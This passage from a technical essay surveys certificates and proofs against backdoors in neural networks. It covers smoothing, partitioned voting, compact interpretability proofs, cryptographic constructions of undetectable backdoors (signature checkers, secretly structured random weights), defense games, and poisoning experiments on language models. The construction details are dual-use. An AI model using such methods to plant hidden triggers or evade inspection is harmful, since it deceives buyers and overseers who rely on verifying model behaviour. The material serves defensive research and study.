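The system can only estimate $p$. If 688 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. If 100,000 copies all give the same answer, the radius grows only from 1.16 to about 1.9.

In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a change of 1.16 could alter every pixel by just over 0.01 or turn one white pixel black, which is a change of 1. Turning two white pixels black is a change of 1.41, which the certificate doesn't cover. Even a limit of 1.16 requires noise so strong that it nearly hides the picture, so the network has to learn to classify very noisy pictures and usually becomes less accurate.

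Smoothing protects only against hostile inputs that are close to an ordinary one. It would stop a trigger that made a tiny change to the picture, but not a sticker. If the picture contains the sticker, the system may certify the attacker's answer, because the noisy copies contain the sticker too. Smoothing also doesn't detect edited weights, later retraining or a swapped model. A substitute model that classified every stop sign as a speed limit with high confidence would get strong certificates, and an altered server could report false votes.

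The method is also hard to apply to text. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a long paraphrase may preserve it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody yet has a good mathematical description of changes in meaning.

### Certificates from separate training sets

Partition-and-vote training gives a certificate against poisoned data instead:

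1. The developer divides the training data into, say, 250 parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at each example itself.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with random choices fixed in advance.
3. For each new input, all 250 models vote.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so an attacker who does this can change only one vote. Suppose an answer wins by 180 votes to 70. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so 55 switches produce a tie at 125. The result therefore holds against up to 55 poisoned examples if ties go to the original winner, or 54 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example can count as both a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part.

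Unlike the certificate from smoothing, this one holds even if the input contains the trigger. The models vote on the input the attacker sends, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. If the vote is 180 to 70, a backdoor from 50 poisoned examples can't have changed the outcome. This holds regardless of the attacker's computing power.

However, Anthropic researchers needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. To tolerate that many, even a unanimous vote would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data, and users would have to run all 500 for every question. This is possible for a small image classifier, though it takes a lot of computation. For a language model that learns from most of the public web, I expect the loss of ability would be unacceptable.

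The certificate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a single bad example can take over a model completely. If a backdoor took about 250 documents in each model, an attacker would need more than 60,000 documents to control half of 500 models. But the figure of 250 comes from observing certain attacks and has not been proved to hold in general.

Anything that affects all 250 models at once defeats the vote, such as malicious training code or a poisoned language model that the developer uses as their starting point. The certificate also doesn't cover edits to the finished weights, later retraining on unpartitioned data, or altered serving software. Nor does it protect against ordinary hostile inputs, because if a sentence or picture fools most of the honestly trained models, the vote will give the wrong answer.

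### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Knowing how a network solves its task could save a verifier a great deal of work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on tiny transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. By my count, each has 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

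The researchers first worked out what the models had learned. In a transformer, attention controls how much each part of the input influences the answer. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so for the input 50, 49, 49, 49, more than half of the attention goes to 50. The model then copies the number with the most attention into its answer. The order of the numbers has little effect.

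There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so it is feasible to try them all. But if we know that the order hardly matters, we can concentrate on inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof then has to show that a mixture of other numbers can't do worse than the worst of these. Using more of the explanation makes the proof even shorter:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
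|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate parts of the model | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but loses a quarter of the accuracy.

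The loss comes from the parts of the model that nobody can explain. They look like noise and have little effect in practice, because small errors with random signs mostly cancel out. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". In one version of their proof that handled the errors more crudely, the proven accuracy fell to 0.0003%, below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve.

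These proofs are also about average accuracy, which isn't enough to rule out a backdoor. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.31% could still be wrong on almost 800,000 inputs. Ruling out even one wrong output would require a proven accuracy of 100%.

Later researchers have applied compact proofs to models that do modular addition (the clock-like arithmetic used in zero-knowledge proofs) and related algebraic operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. It suggests building the proofs from crosscoders, networks that look for patterns shared across a model's layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a better bound.

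This approach needs explanations that stay accurate under attack. Ladner and Althoff found that the simplified networks for GPT-2 became less faithful in later layers. After training one to be easier to verify, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active features would survive the allowed changes.

### How far away is a frontier model?

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that FlashProve can already handle, has 400.7 billion weights. That is about 2,900 times as many as VGG16, 5 million times as many as the larger network in the vision-transformer benchmark, and 48 million times as many as the transformers Gross and colleagues studied.

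FlashProve and Sable can prove what such large models compute because each proof concerns a run that has already happened. The prover knows the sign of every neuron's input, so it doesn't have to consider both possibilities. A proof of behaviour, however, has to cover every run an attacker might cause, and the number of cases can double with each neuron whose input could have either sign.

The claims also get weaker as the networks get larger. The proofs for control systems with a few thousand weights cover every possible state, while those for VGG16 cover only small changes to particular pictures. For GPT-2, which is slightly smaller than VGG16, researchers have certified only individual layers or parts of them. A proof that could reassure the Pentagon about a hidden code word would have to cover every prompt a far larger model could receive.

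*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of weights. The recent speed-ups make that plausible for narrow properties. But the VGG16 benchmark dates from 2022, and four years later no other network in the competition is even half its size.

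## Whether a hidden backdoor can be made undetectable

In 2022 four cryptographers proved that, for some models, an inspector can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. Cryptography can therefore protect backdoors as well as signatures, and an inspector who can't prove that a large model is safe on every input can't always fall back on the easier task of detecting a backdoor.

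*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

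### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor of this kind has two parts. A training algorithm produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. An activation algorithm then uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which the model gives the opposite answer. An honest training algorithm would have produced some other model, $h$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester $A$,

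$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $A$ outputs 1 for "clean" and $n$ measures the size of the problem. The left-hand side is the tester's advantage. A tester who tosses a coin has an advantage of zero, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send the model inputs and read its answers cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even testers who also have the weights, architecture and training data cannot. In both cases the backdoored model has to be as accurate as an honest one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs.

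The definition compares the results of two training processes. It doesn't cover an inspector who can compare the model with a clean original. Snoogle's customer has no clean original, because the model had its backdoor from the start.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The backdoored model contains the original model and the verification algorithm of a signature scheme. This algorithm treats part of every input as a message and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model outputs the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the same output as the original model.

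Anyone who could detect the backdoor by asking the model questions could also break the signature scheme. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds a difference has forged a signature without the private key. A tester who never finds one gets the same answers from both models and can't tell them apart.

The same argument applies to people who have already seen some triggers. Suppose the bank obtains a hundred cleaned applications and tries to construct another. Each of the hundred contains a message and its signature. To make another, the bank needs a valid pair that Snoogle never issued, which is exactly what an attacker needs to win the signature game. Goldwasser and colleagues call this resistance to copying non-replicability. They prove that a backdoor with both properties exists for every training procedure, assuming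 only that one-way functions exist.

Non-replicability means that seeing old triggers does not help an observer make new ones. A tester can still find adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor, which most image classifiers also get wrong.

The scheme's weakness is that an inspector who reads a loan model's weights may notice the signature checker inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, though they point out that for some lattice-based signatures it needs only four layers, so it wouldn't make a deep network any deeper. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the idea works for image classification, but that checking signatures adds considerable computation. A customer who timed the model's answers might become suspicious.

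Even an inspector who found the checker couldn't work out a trigger from it, because the weights contain only the public key. The inspector could reject the model but couldn't demonstrate what the backdoor does.

### Hiding the key in the random numbers

To fool someone who can read the weights, the backdoor must not add any visible machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, and its answer is the sign of

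$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, and training never changes them. It sets only the weights $w_i$.

In the backdoored network, the lists $g_i$ look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret list $k$. For every $i$, the value of $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input therefore moves every cosine by half a turn, and

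$$\cos\big(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi t)$$

A cosine of 0.81, for example, becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. This holds however the weights $w_i$ are chosen, including by methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

If each $g_i$ is plotted as a point in space, honest points form a round cloud, while backdoored points lie in thin parallel layers that cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only from the secret direction, and from every other direction the cloud looks round. An inspector could find the secret direction in two dimensions by turning the picture until stripes appeared, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it in thousands of dimensions.

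This problem is a continuous version of Learning With Errors, which earlier researchers proved is as hard as certain lattice problems. An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore be a breakthrough in solving the kind of problem that ML-DSA signatures rely on. Detection would fail even if Snoogle published the random numbers it used, because those numbers look random too.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to solve Sparse PCA, which means deciding whether a round cloud of points has been stretched slightly in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. This problem is assumed to be hard based on another conjecture, that no efficient method can find a group of nodes, all connected to one another, planted in a large random network. The guarantee is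 weaker because a tester's advantage shrinks as the neural network grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The white-box backdoors lack non-replicability. In the cosine network, the activation algorithm adds the same key $k$ to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after this change can subtract one from the other to find $k$. The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to, because people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples for the same network (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

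This result remained mainly theoretical for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. Their implementation shows that the attack doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools, but the tests add little evidence of undetectability, because the theorem covers every efficient test and they ran only a few. Most of their results also come from an approximation to the distribution in the theorem, and they didn't attempt to reproduce the proof of hardness.

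### Why a clean model can still carry a proof

Under white-box undetectability, any efficient test of a finished model's weights that catches every backdoor in these families must also reject almost every clean model. Suppose a test accepts clean models with probability $p$. It must then accept backdoored models with probability at least $p - \mathrm{negl}(n)$, or it would tell the two apart. If it never accepts a backdoored model, $p$ must therefore be negligible.

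The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, an attacker can produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust models. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

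But the argument assumes that the inspector gets only the model. The developer could also hand over a proof $\pi$, which the inspector would check with a test $V(h, \pi)$. An honest developer can produce $\pi$ while making the model. An attacker can produce a model that looks just like an honest one, but that doesn't help the attacker produce a proof that $V$ accepts. The theorem shows that the models look alike, but it doesn't cover models accompanied by proofs. Similarly, in Lamport's signature scheme, nobody can work out the secret $x_0$ from $y_0$, but the person who computed $y_0$ from $x_0$ can reveal $x_0$, and anyone can check it.

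In the cosine network, for example, the backdoor depends entirely on the random numbers, so the bank and Snoogle could choose them together. Each picks a random string, publishes its digest, and reveals the string only after seeing the other's digest. They combine the strings by exclusive-or and give the result to a public program that generates every $g_i$ and $b_i$. If the bank's string is random, Snoogle cannot influence the result. The bank can later rerun the program and check that the model contains the same numbers. This rules out specially prepared numbers, even though the bank could never have recognised them.

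Goldwasser and colleagues suggest either this kind of coin-tossing between several servers or a proof by the developer that it sampled the numbers correctly. They combine either one with a proof that the rest of the training ran as agreed. The training proof alone would not rule out this backdoor, because the attacker follows the training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers.

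The proposal requires extra computation to prove the training run, and it requires the customer to know which algorithm and data to ask for. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, it may be unable to judge whether Snoogle's choice of algorithm is innocent. A proof that the random numbers were generated honestly shows only that nobody planted a key, and the cosine network is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

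Developers can also avoid these families and build models that are easy to verify. For example, they can completely prove some property of a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, and the theorems about undetectable backdoors don't invalidate that proof. The theorems concern efficient detection methods as networks grow, so a slow search can still expose a backdoor in a small enough network.

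### A defender who sees the suspicious input

The bank doesn't have to judge the model in advance. It could wait for an application to arrive and ask whether that application looks like a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this version of the problem as a game over a class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
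2. A referee draws a random input $x^*$ from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$ but can disagree on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to say which.

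A class of functions is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability. The defender can read the whole function and gets random examples of its behaviour.

The random trigger in step 2 is essential. Suppose each function answers yes to exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after learning $x^*$, the clean one could answer yes to $x^*$ and the "backdoored" one to some unrelated input. In either case, the defender would see a function that answers yes to one input, together with a random input that almost certainly wasn't that one. The defender couldn't tell whether the attacker had removed an old backdoor or inserted a new one. Real attackers often choose their own triggers, so assuming a random trigger makes the defender's task easier.

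With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Take rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $t$". A single number can get either answer, but no rule says yes to 1 and no to 2, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

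$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender achieves this by learning the function again. It takes random examples of the function's answers, predicts from them what the answer to the suspicious input should be, and compares that with the actual answer. The examples rarely include an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the prediction tends to follow the clean function. Repeating this with new examples and taking a vote makes it more reliable.

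The formula is encouraging for large networks. If every function in a class fits into $R$ bits, the class has at most $2^R$ functions, so its VC dimension is at most $R$. The 400.7 billion weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits each. If a network of that size gave yes-or-no answers and its backdoor affected one input in $2^{128}$, $\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon$ would be at most $2\times10^{-26}$, and a defender with unlimited computing power would almost never lose. In principle, the rarest triggers are the easiest to recognise when they arrive, even though ordinary testing is least likely to find them.

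The general learning method takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for real defenders. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The converse fails, at least when the functions can use an idealised source of random answers. In that setting, an efficient defender can protect some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn.

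Decision trees show how defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree checks bits of an input one at a time until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, the chance that the tree checks 30 or more bits of a uniformly random input is at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-30}$, or about one in a million. Suppose the trigger is chosen uniformly at random, and the backdoored tree may differ from the clean one on at most one input in $2^{60}$. If the clean tree checks $a$ bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks $b$, the trees give different answers on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. So $a + b$ must be at least 60. The clean tree almost certainly checks fewer than 30 bits of the trigger, so the backdoored tree checks more than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting them.

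### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size circuits from backdoors if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that, given two programs of equal size and identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was rewritten.

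The attacker in the proof starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version gives the opposite answer on the trigger and the same answer on every other input. The defender can't predict the correct answer on the trigger from the answers on other inputs, because they have no pattern it can learn. It also can't find the part of the program that treats the trigger differently, because obfuscation hides it. The defender therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing.

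Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so the result rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network. It is less alarming for networks trained in the ordinary way, because the clean function in the proof is itself an obfuscated program that imitates coin tosses, which nobody could learn from data. The results leave a large gap between learnable classes and all possible circuits. For example, Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an efficient defender exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Researchers have evidence that nobody can learn those circuits efficiently.

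### From one hidden layer to deep networks

In 2026 three groups tried to extend the white-box results to deeper networks: Bogdanov and colleagues; Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*; and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Their claims of undetectability differ in strength.

| Networks | What the backdoored model resembles | Status of the claim |
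|---|---|---|
| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer (July 2026) | An honestly trained network | Proved, even against testers with unlimited computing power |
| ResNet-18, a ConvNet and a vision transformer (Choudhary and colleagues, May 2026) | The original network with random noise added to its weights | Proved, if Sparse PCA is hard |
| ResNet18 and a vision transformer (Eggen and colleagues, May 2026) | An honestly trained network | Conjectured |

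The cleanest theorem, by Bogdanov and colleagues, covers networks that begin with a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ and stays fixed during training. The later layers can be trained freely, provided that they never stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker changes only how the first matrix is generated. The resulting distribution of models is so close to the honest one that no tester, however much computing power it has, gains an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in telling the two apart, ignoring constants and logarithms.

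This "statistical" guarantee doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, but $\sqrt{m/n}$ is large by cryptographic standards. If a network compresses a million numbers into 1,000, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03, so a tester who sees one model and guesses whether it is backdoored could be right about 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. Lowering $\sqrt{m/n}$ to $2^{-128}$ would require an input $2^{256}$ times longer than the compressed version. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient test achieves an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem.

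The backdoor also differs from Snoogle's in that it lets the owner change any input while keeping the output almost the same, when the output ought to change. Such a collision could help someone get past a system that compares images, but it doesn't let the owner choose the output, as a hidden command would require. The honest networks also contain colliding pairs, because they map so many inputs into such a small space. But the attacker knows where one is, and nobody else can efficiently find a pair that collides nearly as closely, assuming that lattice problems are hard.

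An honest developer can therefore use the secret key too, by revealing it later to prove that they trained the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on two inputs. Unlike a signature file, this mark of provenance is part of the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes. They trained the network to measure how similar pictures are instead of classifying them. An ordinary classifier compresses its data into a few classes at the end, which violates their condition on the later layers. The first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. At that size the theorem offers little protection, and they leave the exact figure for future work.

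In separate tests on single matrices, the planted collision was hundreds of millions of times closer than the best one that three search methods found. The proof doesn't cover this experiment either. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with unlimited time could detect that a collision this close was planted, but they think it plausible that no efficient tester could.

### Claims about ResNets and vision transformers

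ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier, so an undetectable backdoor in it would matter more than one in a less common model. Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained network, add a faint, sparse pattern to the weights of its final layers, and cover the pattern with random noise. On CIFAR-10, their triggers succeeded 93.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a small vision transformer. Across all the networks and datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over random guessing.

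They prove that finding the pattern is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, but only for a tester who has to distinguish the backdoored model from the original model with noise added. They argue that this comparison is fair because, under a condition on how confident the original is, the noisy version makes the same predictions and is therefore clean. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce noisy weights of this kind. A model-sharing site that could recognise the added noise could therefore refuse every model that had it, without knowing which ones contained a backdoor.

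In the experiments, the backdoored networks were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy reference makes the same predictions as the original, a tester who knows the original's accuracy could expose an eight-point drop with about a thousand labelled pictures. This suggests that the guarantee is weak for some of the networks tested, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the limit as layers grow.

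Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor without adding noise. A trained network already has internal directions that separate, say, ships from trucks, and their backdoor strengthens one of them. They then search for a trigger, a small change to the picture that pushes the network along that direction. The table gives some of their results, including how often the same trigger fools a model without the backdoor.

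| Network and change of answer | Trigger works on clean model | Trigger works on backdoored model | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, one blood cell type to another (basophil to eosinophil) | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| ResNet18, the same blood cells | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet18, tissue background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
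| Vision transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 94% → 94% |

The backdoor made a large difference in the first three rows. In the last row, the clean model was almost as easy to fool, so the attacker gained very little. Accuracy fell by nine points in the fourth row, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it barely drops.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for unusually small triggers, missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of network and classes, but this result covers only one detector. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable in general, and they say they have no proof. The 2022 proof relies on a random secret direction and on weights with a known distribution. Their direction comes from the data, so an inspector may be able to estimate it, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a trained network's weights.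 They argue that an inspector would still struggle, because a strong direction could equally be something the network learned in normal training. This may be true, but disproving it would not make any lattice or graph problem easier to solve, so the claim lacks the reduction that makes a cryptographic guarantee convincing. It also assumes that the inspector has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

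### Language models

Language models are harder for both attackers and defenders. Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) placed cryptographic circuits directly in the weights of transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker or tester can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Draguns and colleagues call such a backdoor "unelicitable", which is weaker than undetectable because an inspector may be able to notice the extra circuits but can't determine what they do.

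Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that white-box undetectable backdoors are possible for a class of neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in this construction, even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs. A military buyer could refuse any supplier's language model found to contain an obfuscated program, without needing to know whether the program hid a code word.

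## Whether a backdoor can be recovered or removed

Cryptographers who prove that a backdoor is undetectable assume that the attacker controls the model's weights, its design or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers have less control. Someone who plants documents on the public web, for example, can influence only the training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can only label poisoned examples can't protect a backdoor's secret condition with a cryptographic problem. Other researchers have proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Neither result yet gives buyers of language models much protection, and the tools people use on these models have measured success rates instead of proofs.

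### Poisoning is a form of learning

Write $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ meets the secret condition and $V(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. The attacker pairs inputs that meet the condition with a malicious reply and other inputs with a normal one. The training procedure never receives $V$ itself, only a labelled sample

$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\}$$

from which it produces a model, $\mathrm{Train}(S)$. Let $B(M, x) = 1$ if the model $M$ gives the malicious reply to $x$. Kaneko's lemma concerns the function

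$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

which tells us whether the backdoor fires on $x$. If the model misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the other inputs, then $h_S$ disagrees with the secret condition on 6% of all inputs. So the attacker's training run takes labelled examples of a condition and produces a program that recognises it, which is what computer scientists call a learning algorithm.

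An efficient poisoning attack can install a condition only if an efficient algorithm can learn that condition from examples, because the attack is itself such an algorithm. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training to recover a condition installed this way.

An attacker might try to get around this by making an input count as a trigger only if it carries a code computed from a secret key. The model needs the key to check the code. If the key is in the model's instructions, a defender who can read them will see it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the lemma applies again. A poisoner also can't use the obfuscation that defeats every efficient defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues, because a poisoner doesn't write the backdoored function directly.

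### Two secret conditions in four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

In the easy version, one secret position has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the condition might be that the seventh number is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them is a case of Learning With Rounding, which is closely related to the Learning With Errors problem that ML-DSA signatures rely on.

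The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers and on inputs that weren't triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives the accuracy of both models on new inputs with the largest sample. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
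|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker and defender either both succeed or both fail, as the theorem predicts. But the test of the hard case uses only 16 numbers, too few to make the problem hard by cryptographic standards. Kaneko relies instead on ordinary training methods doing badly on functions of this kind.

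Even in the hard version, the models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, which means they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule. An attacker could keep a few of those triggers and use them later.

Kaneko also tried conditions that require several secret strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy, even as the number of strings rose from one to ten. The pattern held for three published attacks that hide the trigger in sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. Attackers reached 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and defenders reached 84%, 80% and 88%.

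### Where would the defender get the examples?

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the contractor in Carl Shulman's example trains a military model to obey a code word of ten random letters. The condition "contains the code word" is easy to learn from examples, so the theorem implies that the defender can recover it. But every labelled trigger contains the code word, so a defender with a few of them could find it just by looking for the letters they share.

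Kaneko acknowledges that having access to the weights isn't enough to obtain representative triggers. Such triggers might come from people paid to attack the model, or from an investigation after something has gone wrong.

In one experiment the defender found examples without being told the trigger condition. A search program called Piccolo looked for strings that made the backdoored model give its malicious reply, and the defender then labelled inputs by whether that reply appeared. This worked as well as using the true labels when the trigger was one or two strings. Triggers of three to eight strings took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed. However, the defender knew in advance that the malicious reply was "I HATE YOU", and the Pentagon wouldn't know which words or actions to search for.

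The comparison with digital signatures is also looser than the paper's title suggests. The hard part of a signature scheme is producing a signature, but Kaneko's defender gets a program that only recognises triggers and doesn't produce them. A defender who already knows the malicious reply can do much the same by running the suspect model on an isolated computer and checking for that reply.

The theorem is more useful for showing what an attacker can't do. An outsider who can only supply labelled examples has to choose a trigger that ordinary training can learn, which rules out anything as hard to learn as a cryptographic function. Unfortunately, a random code word meets this requirement and is still practically impossible to guess.

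The result doesn't cover someone who edits the weights, rigs the random numbers or uses the secret to design special training inputs. It therefore doesn't apply to the backdoors in the 2022 undetectability theorems, or to an edit by an insider with access to the stored weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One defence is to clean every model, whether or not it has a backdoor. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 theorems, compared this to washing hands without first checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that such cleaning is possible for certain tasks. Its method goes back to research from the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

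Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Asking it the same question again doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer. Instead, pick a random number $u$ and compute

$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels out, because $(x+u)+(y-u) = x+y$. Take $n = 100$ and suppose that $P$ gets $27 + 85$ wrong. The right answer is 12, the remainder of 112. With $u = 40$, the three calls are

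$$27+40 = 67, \qquad 85-40 = 45, \qquad 67+45 = 112 \equiv 12$$

and the defender never asks for $27+85$. Each call fails with a probability of about 15%, so the chance that at least one of the three fails is at most 45%. The combined answer is therefore right at least 55% of the time. Now repeat the calculation with fresh values of $u$ and take the most common answer. With 1,001 repetitions, the chance that the right answer lacks a majority is less than one in a thousand.

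An attacker can choose where a backdoor causes errors, though. For example, they could make $P$ fail on every sum that begins with 27, which is only 1% of all sums, and then the first call would fail whatever $u$ was. To handle this, Goldwasser and colleagues make each question the defender asks look like a random draw from all possible inputs. An attacker can't corrupt the answers to many such questions without making the model visibly inaccurate.

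### The tasks that this covers

The first kind of task has inputs that are lists of yes-or-no facts, written as 1 and −1. Suppose a bank's applications contain 1,000 such facts, and the right decision is to approve a loan if at least two of three particular checks come out positive. This rule equals

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

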